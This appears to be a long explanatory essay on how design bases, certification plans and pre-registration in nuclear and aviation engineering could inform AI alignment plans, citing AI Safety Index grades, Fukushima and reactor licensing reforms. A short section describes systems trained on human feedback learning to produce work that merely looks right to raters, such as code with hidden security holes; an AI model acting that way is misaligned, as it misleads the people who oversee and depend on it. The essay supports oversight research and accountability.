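# Design-Basis and Pre-Registration Practices from Safety-Critical Engineering Applied to AI Alignment Plans

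## Stating assumptions and success criteria in advance

In several fields where failures can kill people, those who want to build or sell something must write an advance statement, a document that fixes what they intend to show, their assumptions and their success criteria before they gather the evidence. An applicant for a nuclear reactor licence sets out a design basis, which lists the functions the plant must perform and the conditions and accidents it must withstand, with limits for each. An aircraft maker agrees a certification plan with its regulator, listing the aviation rules that apply and how it will show compliance with each. A clinical trial team pre-registers its trial by depositing the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan in a dated record before anyone sees the results.

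Safety-critical engineers state their assumptions and success criteria in advance, but developers of advanced AI have no settled equivalent for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. They publish a good deal about safety, and some critics think this practice is what that work lacks. Others think the science of AI is still too young to support it. The debate stems from a complaint by outside reviewers that no AI company has published a testable plan for keeping systems more capable than people under control.

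### The AI Safety Index

Much of the evidence for the complaint comes from the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven academics and policy specialists to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The existential safety domain covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. On the scorecard for that domain, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six (Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) got an F. The institute's accompanying text gives the highest grade as C-, which does not match the scorecard.

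Earlier panels were no more lenient. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave three Ds and five Fs in December 2025, and the institute reported that no company scored above a D in the summer 2025 edition.

On the panel's scale, a D means vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control, an F means no credible strategy, and an A would require an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which outscored the rest on their research record and their support for outside researchers. The institute's staff also searched for public plans that put numerical bounds on the risk of alignment or control failing, and found none at any of the nine companies.

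In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes one panellist, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Russell says that this is the standard for nuclear reactors, and that the companies concede the risk could be as high as one in three.

The grades warrant caution because the panellists worked mostly from public material, and only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell a poor strategy from poor disclosure. Z.ai, for example, replied that it has an internal strategy that it has not published. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also campaigns for AI regulation, so it is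 not a disinterested grader. But the finding about missing plans depends much less on judgement than the grades do, because a company could refute it by pointing to a document. An unpublished strategy may be good, but outsiders cannot know whether the company wrote it before or after the results it is supposed to govern.

### Why human judgement runs out

Developers use alignment methods to give an AI system the goals and behaviour they intend. Many of these methods rely on people judging the system's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard example, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second model on many thousands of these choices to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the original system to give answers that the second model scores highly.

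A system trained on human judgments learns to produce what the judges approve of, which is useful as long as the judges approve of good work. A person comparing two summaries of a news story can read the story to check them. But if the same person compares two programs of 50,000 lines, one of which contains a subtle security hole, they will mostly choose the one that looks tidier. Training then reinforces whatever looks right. Hiring more judges does little to help, because they will tend to miss the same hole and their errors won't cancel out.

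The same weakness affects the test. If the developers check the finished system by asking people to rate a new batch of its programs, those people will overlook the kind of fault that the first group overlooked, and the system will pass. When a method and its test depend on the same human judgement, they fail together, and the scores don't reveal the failure.

Some work, such as a formal mathematical proof, avoids the problem because a computer can check every step, however long the proof is. No comparable program can check whether an AI system's research into its own safety is sound. This gap is becoming more pressing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects in its policy on severe risks that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment.

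Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot evaluate unaided, often with the help of other AI systems. For example, one system might search a long program for faults, and a person would then check each reported fault, which is easier than finding it. This works only if the system reports the faults that matter and the person can tell real faults from spurious ones. Developers can write down both assumptions and test them on problems where somebody already knows the answer. They also have to assume that success on those problems carries over to problems where nobody knows the answer, which is much harder to test.

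### Two reasons for writing it down first

Suppose a county has repaired a 20-metre road bridge and wants to reopen it to lorries of up to 40 tonnes. Engineers park two lorries, weighing 60 tonnes together, in the middle of the span and measure how far the deck sags. It sags 17 millimetres, when they had predicted 14.

If nobody set a limit before the test, people will easily find reasons to accept a sag of 17 millimetres. The calculation was only approximate, the gauges may read a little high, and 17 millimetres is less than a thousandth of the span. All of this may be true and raised in good faith. But if the deck had sagged 13 millimetres, nobody would have looked for faults in the gauges. People are examining the evidence more closely because they dislike the result. If a limit of 15 millimetres has been on file since the month before, the bridge fails the test, and anyone who still wants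 to open it has to argue openly for an exception. The limit may still be wrong, since recording it early only stops people from changing it to fit the result.

The other reason to state assumptions in advance is that someone else can check them before the test. An outside engineer who reads the test plan a month ahead may notice that the lorries are due at noon, when the sun warms the top of the deck and arches the span upward by several millimetres, enough to hide a failure. A phone call is enough to move the test to dawn. The same engineer may ask about the bearings, which let the ends of the beams slide. If rust has locked them, the bridge will be stiffer in the test than under a heavier load that breaks them loose, so the measured sag will make the bridge look stiffer than it is. Inspecting the bearings takes a morning, while discovering the problem after the bridge has reopened could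 have much more serious consequences.

A sealed statement with a reliable date would stop the engineers from moving their limit, but it would not draw anyone's attention to the bearings. For that, people who are able to object have to see the statement while an objection can still change something. AI developers do not always leave time for this. OpenAI indicated to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, by which time any risk from internal use had already begun.

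### Seven questions for an advance statement

A statement written in advance can still be too vague to do either job. Seven questions help to tell whether it commits its authors to anything. The answers for the bridge test follow.

| Question | Answer for the bridge |
|---|---|
| What do its authors claim? | The repaired bridge can carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes. |
| Under which conditions? | One lorry on the bridge at a time, at no more than 30 km/h, until the next inspection. |
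| Against which hazards? | A moderately overweight lorry, or a jolt from a rough surface. Floods and metal fatigue are outside the claim. |
| By what method will they show it? | Two lorries, 60 tonnes together, stand at mid-span for an hour at dawn while gauges record the sag. |
| What result counts as pass or fail? | The bridge passes if the deck sags no more than 15 mm and recovers nine-tenths of that within an hour of unloading. Anything else is a fail. |
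| Who judges? | A county engineer who had no part in the repair. |
| How may people change the statement? | In writing, with a date and a reason, before the lorries arrive. After that the limits stand, and the engineers report any departure from the plan. |

The conditions in the second row make up the operating envelope, the range within which a safety claim is meant to hold. For a method that depends on human feedback, an accurate envelope would have to include a condition like "tasks whose results our raters can judge". A developer who wrote that down would then have to consider what protects users when the system works on other tasks.

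The table needs a separate row for hazards so that readers can see which ones are missing. Nobody reading the table could mistake the load test for evidence about floods. One panellist complained to the Future of Life Institute that AI companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to examine. Without that discussion, a reader cannot tell whether a company chose to leave out a hazard or never thought of it.

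The pass mark is an acceptance criterion, which is a result fixed beforehand that decides whether a claim passes or fails. It can be a simple measurement rather than the probability of disaster Russell asks for. The bridge's criterion is a distance in millimetres, which anyone with a gauge can check. The county can infer something about safety from that distance only because engineers have a well-tested theory of how beams bend, which connects a small sag under 60 tonnes to a low chance of collapse under 40. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting a model's score on a test to the goals it will pursue later, in situations the test did not contain.

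That gap is the strongest argument that the engineering practice cannot yet be applied to AI. Z.ai made a mild version of this argument in its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, which said that the field is developing quickly and that there are many uncertainties about possible solutions. The uncertainty is real, but it makes some of the seven answers harder to give than others. A developer that cannot yet justify a pass mark can still state the claim, the conditions and the hazards, and label the pass mark provisional. The companies' published thresholds for severe risks mostly fall short of this. The institute found that they are rarely quantitative and do not make clear what specific evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

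The people who repair the bridge do not judge whether the repair succeeded. The index's reviewers found almost no company with a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and they criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal group that advises it on safety. An internal judge is better than none, but a company with a launch date has the same reasons to accept an unfavourable result as the county with a closed road has to accept 17 millimetres, and it usually has more money at stake.

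The last question covers deviations, which are any departures from the advance statement, disclosed or not. Banning all changes would be foolish, because people learn things between writing a plan and carrying it out. The important questions are when a change is made, who can see it and what may justify it. Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks shows how much a commitment can change between versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first version said that the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards were not ready in time. The second said that its response "may involve" a hold. The institute found no such commitment in the third.

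OpenAI stated in advance that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics can see this rule, but its trigger has nothing to do with whether OpenAI's own system is safe. A county with the same rule could raise the sag limit for its bridge whenever a neighbouring county opened a weaker one. Several companies' recent calls for an option to pause AI development are even less definite. In the institute's reading, they leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

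According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. A developer under such a rule can still loosen a commitment after seeing an unfavourable result, but it must disclose and justify the change.

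## Nuclear reactors: the design basis and the Fukushima tsunami

Before a company can run a power reactor in the United States, it must answer most of the seven questions in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has already settled some of the answers. Most of the NRC's reactor rules are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so engineers cite them by numbers such as 10 CFR 50.46.

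### From the design basis to the safety analysis report

The US regulation 10 CFR 50.2 defines design bases as the specific functions that a structure, system or component must perform, together with the values or ranges of values that bound its design. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, repeats this definition word for word in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). A value may come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of a postulated accident. For example, the design basis of an emergency pump might include delivering 200 litres of water a second to the reactor core against a stated pressure. Anyone with a flow meter and a pressure gauge can later check whether the pump does so.

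Applicants cannot choose the functions freely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Appendix A to Part 50) contains 55 criteria, grouped under headings such as overall requirements and protection by multiple barriers. Most contain no numbers. Criterion 35, for example, requires a system that can cool the core after the reactor loses its coolant. Criterion 2 covers natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Designers must consider the worst events on record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records are short and imprecise.

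The applicant then analyzes how the design would respond to a list of accidents. The list traditionally comes from Chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC reviewers use, and includes a stopped coolant pump, a broken steam pipe and a control rod ejected from the core. It grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors. A design-basis accident is one that the plant must withstand without harm to the public. The rules use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment counts as safety-related, but 10 CFR 50.2 does not define it, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of reforms the NRC proposed in July 2026.

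Under the single-failure rule, the analyst must also assume that one more thing goes wrong in each accident. If a pipe breaks and the plant has two pumps to cool the core, the analyst assumes that one fails to start, so the other must be able to cool the core alone. Appendix A counts several failures with one cause as a single failure. If one burst pipe could flood a basement that holds both diesel generators, having two gives no protection against that flood, so the designer must separate them or keep the water out.

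The applicant puts all of this in a safety analysis report, submitting a preliminary version to get a construction permit and a final version to get an operating licence. The final version is the fullest advance statement in the American system. It describes the design bases, the methods of analysis and the evidence that the equipment can do its job, and NRC staff review it before the plant runs.

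In a draft guide also titled *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, the NRC admitted that its staff had applied the definition inconsistently and that the amount of information in final reports varied widely. Inspectors in the mid-1980s found that some plant owners had not maintained their design-basis information. Without it, an engineer replacing a valve after twenty years cannot check the new one against the original design values.

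### The emergency cooling rule in numbers

Reactor fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding, usually made of a zirconium alloy. If a large coolant pipe breaks, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and turns the metal into brittle oxide. When the emergency system floods the core with cold water, brittle tubes can shatter, and the rubble may block the cooling water.

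The acceptance criteria for this accident are in 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*). The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2200 °F (about 1204 °C) anywhere. Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The other two criteria have no numerical limits. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel's radioactivity requires.

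The applicant has to calculate the effects of pipe breaks of different sizes in different places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with coolant pouring from both ends. The worst case decides the result. For the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the safety analysis report as revised in 2007 gave a peak temperature of 2110 °F for the worst break. The design therefore met the temperature limit by 90 °F.

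An applicant can reach such a figure in two ways. The older way, set out in Appendix K to Part 50, is to build pessimistic assumptions into the model. The analyst assumes, among other things, that the reactor was running 2 per cent above its licensed power and that decay heat is 20 per cent higher than the values in a 1971 industry standard. The calculation gives one deliberately high temperature, which the analyst compares directly with 2200 °F.

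Since 1988, applicants have also been allowed to use a realistic model if they compare it with experiments and estimate its uncertainty. They must then show a high probability that the accident would stay within the limits, and NRC guidance accepts 95 per cent. A common method is to run the model 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.048, so an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the highest result is at or above that percentile. The temperature limit is 2200 °F, so a design whose highest result is 2050 °F passes on temperature, while one whose highest result is 2230 °F fails even if its average is 1800 °F.

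The arithmetic works only if the analyst fixes the number of runs beforehand. An analyst who keeps running new batches of 59 until every run in one batch stays below 2200 °F will probably get a pass eventually, but that pass will be little evidence that the reactor meets the limit.

The rule also covers mistakes in the model. At least once a year, the owner must report any error that affects the calculated temperature. If the errors add up to more than 50 °F, the owner must report them within 30 days. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so if one correction raises the temperature by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 60 °F and the 30-day deadline applies.

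A precise limit can still be the wrong one. According to the *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for keeping the core in a coolable shape. Later experiments showed that cladding can become brittle in ways the original limits did not take into account, and the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. In *Draft Final Rule* (March 2016), McCree, the NRC's top staff official, asked the commissioners to approve the revision. The original limits were still in force in July 2026.

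### Commitments that bind the owner later

Under the traditional two-step procedure, a company could spend billions building a plant under a construction permit and then have to argue over whether the plant could operate. The alternative is a combined licence, which the eCFR defines as a construction permit and operating licence in one, with conditions. The conditions include a long table of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. Each entry lists a design commitment, a way of checking it and the result that counts as success. The owner may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

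Southern Nuclear was the first company to complete this route, with units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC issued the licences in February 2012. Southern Nuclear had to close 398 entries for unit 3 and 364 for unit 4, and the NRC made its findings for unit 3 in August 2022 and for unit 4 in July 2023. The checks led the company to redo some work on unit 3, where inspectors found in 2021 that workers had not properly separated safety-related cables from others.

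The criteria could still be changed, though. One entry set a minimum gap between the reactor building and its neighbour, so that the two would not strike each other in an earthquake. Part of a wall on unit 3 was too close. In 2020 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to accept a narrower gap there and submitted an analysis to show that it was still wide enough. A local environmental group asked for a hearing and lost, and the NRC approved the change. The company therefore got the limit changed after seeing the measurement, but it had to apply publicly and give a technical reason, and opponents could object before the decision.

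Once a plant is running, the main control is 10 CFR 50.59, a test of which changes need the regulator's approval. The owner compares the proposed change with the final safety analysis report and answers eight questions. Would an accident or an equipment malfunction become more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse? Could the change cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover? Would it exceed or alter a limit that protects the barriers around the fuel? Does it depart from a method of analysis described in the report? If any answer is yes, the owner must apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise, the owner can make the change and keep a record.

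The weak point is that the owner answers the questions itself. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 after judging that most of the change needed no license amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of others, and the plant never ran again. A full NRC review might also have missed the fault, but the comparison with the safety report gave outsiders little protection when only the owner's engineers made it.

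### Fukushima and the height of the wave

The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast depended on an assumption about how high the sea could rise. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), put the main buildings of units 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres above the local sea-level datum and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The estimated maximum tsunami height changed several times.

| Year | Height of tsunami | Where the figure came from |
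|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake, as measured at a port to the south |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | up to 15.7 m | A trial calculation by Tepco, which it did not adopt |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer data on the seabed and tides |
| 2011 | about 14 to 15 m | Flood marks around units 1 to 4 |

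The first figure came from a record of only a few years and was based on an earthquake on the other side of the ocean. The 2002 method used a wider set of past earthquakes but included no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima. In July 2002 a government panel of seismologists concluded that one could happen anywhere along the trench, and put the chance at about 20 per cent in 30 years.

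In 2008 Tepco's engineers used that forecast to model an earthquake like the one that devastated northern Japan in 1896, moved south to Fukushima, which produced the 15.7 metres. That July, executives decided not to build defences for the time being and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast further. Geologists were meanwhile tracing sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland, and one of them raised that tsunami at a 2009 meeting of the regulator's advisers. Tepco gave the regulator its 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011.

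Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami came over the sea defences and flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators and switchboards. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current, and some lost their batteries as well. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted. An air-cooled generator that served unit 6, on higher ground, kept working and saved units 5 and 6.

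The plant had spare generators, but the same water disabled nearly all of them. The single-failure definition is meant to cover this kind of common cause, and the designers had dealt with it for waves up to the height they assumed, but their analysis did not cover higher ones. Japanese guidance since 1990 had contained a second assumption, that designers need not plan for a long loss of all alternating current because workers could soon restore the power lines or the generators.

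It is still disputed whether Tepco should have acted on the 2008 figure. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. A higher court reversed that order in June 2025, three months after the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges. The judges who sided with the executives did not think the earthquake forecast was reliable enough to oblige the executives to act. Many seismologists had doubted the forecast at the time.

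Tepco had never said in advance how good a forecast would have to be before it changed the tsunami height it assumed. Its executives could therefore ask for more research, which is usually a reasonable request, without breaking any commitment. American plant owners have 30 days to report an error that changes the temperature in a cooling calculation by 50 °F. Tepco had no comparable deadline for reporting an estimate nearly three times the height it was relying on, and outside experts did not see the estimate in time.

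Tohoku Electric was more cautious about the assumption when it planned its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. In the 1960s it chose a site at 14.8 metres, higher than its calculations required. The tsunami reached about 13 metres there, and all three reactors shut down safely.

### Events outside the design basis

Engineers had worried about accidents outside the design basis long before 2011. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, trace the concern to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study estimated the likelihood of various chains of failures, including some that no single design-basis accident covered. One type of accident it rated among the most probable happened four years later at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where minor equipment failures and confused operators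 led to a partial meltdown. The accident inquiry also exposed a flaw in the method, because estimates based only on the equipment had left out the people running it.

The NRC later regulated some beyond-design-basis events one at a time. It made owners prepare for a reactor that fails to shut down when it should, and for the loss of all alternating current. After Fukushima it took a more general approach. An order in 2012, which became a rule in 2019, required plants to keep portable pumps, generators and hoses, with procedures for using them if the installed equipment is lost. The portable equipment has to keep the core, the containment building and the spent-fuel pools cool whatever caused the emergency. Owners also had to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. The NRC's staff wanted the 2019 rule to require that the portable equipment could cope with the recalculated hazards,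 but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and decide the matter case by case.

Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and its 2013 rules required existing plants to meet new tsunami standards and prepare for severe accidents before restarting. The eCFR text of Part 53, the NRC's newer rules for reactors of any type, requires safety equipment to survive floods and tsunamis up to a design-basis level. Any such standard depends on someone choosing that level, and portable pumps are a backup in case it is too low.

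Britain relies less on fixed lists. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals, above all that the operator must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the operator argues in a safety case that it has done so. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British operators still analyse design-basis accidents, and for natural hazards they normally consider events as rare as one in 10,000 years. They must keep reducing risk even after they meet a limit. If a cheap flood barrier would cut the risk further, for example, the operator has to fit it or explain why not. An American applicant knows the 2200 °F limit before starting a design, but a British operator cannot be sure beforehand how much the inspectors will think is enough.

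### The licensing reforms of 2025 and 2026

The American system is changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months (Executive Order 14300). The NRC (2026) released the main package of proposed licensing rules on 1 July 2026, calling it the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades.

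Part of the package would make the design basis more explicit. The proposed guidance would sort events by how often their initial cause is likely to occur, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC independently of its staff.

| Expected frequency of the initial cause | Category | Treatment |
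|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 reactor-years | Design-basis event | Conservative analysis, relying on safety-related equipment |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic analysis, which may count other equipment that still works |
| Less than once in a million | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

Analysts would have to use the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for each event's frequency, so an event with a very uncertain frequency would tend to land in a stricter category. Sand deposits at Fukushima from the 869 tsunami and earlier ones suggested that such waves came about once in a thousand years, ten times more often than the proposed cut-off. A rule like this would have put them inside the design basis if those estimating the frequency had accepted the geologists' evidence, but it would not have specified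 how high to build.

Other parts would loosen commitments. Applicants could depart from the General Design Criteria by giving a justification in the application, instead of getting the formal exemption they need today. Owners could use estimated risk to pass the first two questions of the 10 CFR 50.59 test. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change would have to add less than one core-damage accident per two million reactor-years, and the plant's total would have to stay below one per 10,000. Its total for large early releases of radioactivity would have to stay below one per 100,000. The limits on these two totals are at least a thousand times looser than the one in a hundred million a year that Stuart Russell gave as the standard for reactors, although they count core damage and radioactive releases, not deaths or the loss of a civilisation.

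Owners could also change some methods of analysis without asking the NRC, if it had approved their procedure for checking models. The reformers have a good argument for this, because many plants still use the methods in their original safety reports, and an owner with a more accurate program may have to seek an amendment before using it. The NRC argues that this discourages better analysis, and it estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The old lists also fit new designs badly. For example, the cooling rule covers uranium oxide pellets in tubes of two named kinds of cladding, so it doesn't help someone designing a molten-salt reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* explains that some developers also want to start work before they have a permit on parts of a plant that don't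 affect safety.

The advisory committee supported the package "at a high level", with reservations. Its members warned that the speed and breadth of the work could leave contradictions between rules, and that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses. They found little guidance on how owners should judge whether a change to a plant preserves its safety margins, and they advised the NRC to audit the first changes that owners approve themselves. They also questioned whether a new kind of reactor has enough layers of protection simply because it complies with rules written for an old kind.

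Guerra and Khlaaf object to the political direction of the reforms. They wrote before the July package appeared, so they criticize the executive orders and related policies. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing governments to drop safety standards without evidence for better ones. They call the 18-month limit arbitrary because it applies whether or not a design has any safety record. They also argue that the NRC has lost independence because a separate order in February 2025 put its rulemaking under White House review.

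Some of their fears have proved more justified than others. The executive order criticized the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk in proportion to its size, and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. A rule proposed in July 2026 would delete the principle, which ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) describes as a foundation of radiation safety for 50 years. But the rule would keep the numerical dose limits that follow from the assumption, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

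Guerra and Khlaaf also criticised a fast track for reactors that the Department of Energy has already approved. The NRC finished a rule on this in October 2026. It lets commercial applicants use results from demonstration reactors run under the energy and war departments. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). This condition is sensible, but how well it protects people will depend on how hard NRC staff look for differences that the applicant missed.

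Outsiders are also getting less time to examine license applications. Newsroom America reported that a rule of 30 October is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the NRC narrowed its advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change. Narrower review makes sense for a reactor that copies one already running safely, as long as somebody checks that the copy will face the same hazards as the original.

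Microsoft and several nuclear companies want to use language models to draft licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf's most basic objection is that the licensing process exists so that people reason about a plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A model could probably write a fluent justification for a 6.1-metre design-basis tsunami, but an engineer who had to write it might have asked about the sand deposits left by earlier tsunamis.

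## Aircraft: certification plans, the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators publish detailed safety rules, and for each new design the maker and the regulator agree on how the maker will show that the design complies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new designs by issuing type certificates. Boeing and the FAA went through this process for the 787 and the 737 MAX and missed a serious error in each. The safety assessment for the 787's batteries gave an estimated failure rate that was far too low. The assessment for a system on the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots that nobody properly rechecked after Boeing made the system more powerful.

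### Agreeing what counts as proof

The manufacturer and the regulator first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For large airliners, most of these rules come from Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. One requires the structure to carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer can show this by bending a complete wing on the ground, and both sides know the pass mark before the wing is built.

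A new aircraft normally has to meet the rules in force when the maker applies for certification. A new version of an old aircraft can keep earlier rules for parts that the changes do not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012, and that the aircraft's certification basis combined recent rules with some from 1967, when the FAA first certified the 737. The FAA set up the review after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and it included members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

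When existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes an example in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. No large airliner had them permanently installed at the time, and the battery rules did not adequately address several of the ways they can fail. In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions, one of which required a design that prevents any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

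The FAA and the applicant work through such questions in issue papers, which record each side's position until the two agree. The FAA (2010) requires its project teams to use them for significant technical, regulatory and administrative issues.

The applicant brings all this together in its certification plan. For each rule, the plan names a means of compliance, which is the kind of evidence the FAA will accept. It also lists the reports the applicant will submit. European practice recognises ten means of compliance, including calculation, laboratory tests, flight tests and inspection. The applicant must keep the plan current, and the FAA must approve revisions. The FAA approved Boeing's first plan for the 787's electrical system in December 2005. In January 2007 it approved a revised plan and let the work go ahead, but it did not finish the special conditions for the batteries until that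 September.

### How severity sets the required rigour

For each aircraft function, the applicant asks what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it should not. The applicant then assigns each failure to a class, which determines how rare the failure must be and how much checking the software needs.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average frequency | Software level | Objectives for the software |
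|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | One in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | One in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Reduced control, or noticeably more work for the crew | One in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience or extra work | One in 1,000 | D | 26 |
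| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

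A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by testing alone. Applicants instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause can stop both pumps, as the flood at Fukushima stopped the generators. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

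Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in the requirements or the code, and engineers have no accepted way to estimate an hourly rate for such failures. DO-178C is a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance. It requires more thorough work when a failure would have worse consequences. At level A, the strictest level, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. Testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a command needs two conditions, they have to test it with both true and then with each one false in turn. Developers must trace their code back to written requirements, which is hard to do for a neural network.

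The software developer's advance statement is called the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. Under DO-178C it must contain:

- an overview of the system and of the functions that software performs in it
- an overview of the software, including safety features such as redundancy
- the certification basis, the proposed means of compliance and the software level, with the failure classes that justify that level
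- the stages of development and how the developer will meet the objectives at each stage
- the records that the developer will produce, and which of them the regulator will receive
- a schedule that gives the regulator time for its reviews
- anything unusual, such as reused software, alternative methods or tools whose output nobody will check
- how the developer will supervise its suppliers

Regulators like to review this plan before much code is written. At the end, the developer files a summary that compares the work with the plans and discloses deviations and known faults.

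The plan commits the developer to a way of working, which makes the finished program more likely to meet its requirements. It gives little protection if the requirements are wrong, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the flight-control software did what its requirements specified.

### The predicted failure rate of the 787 battery

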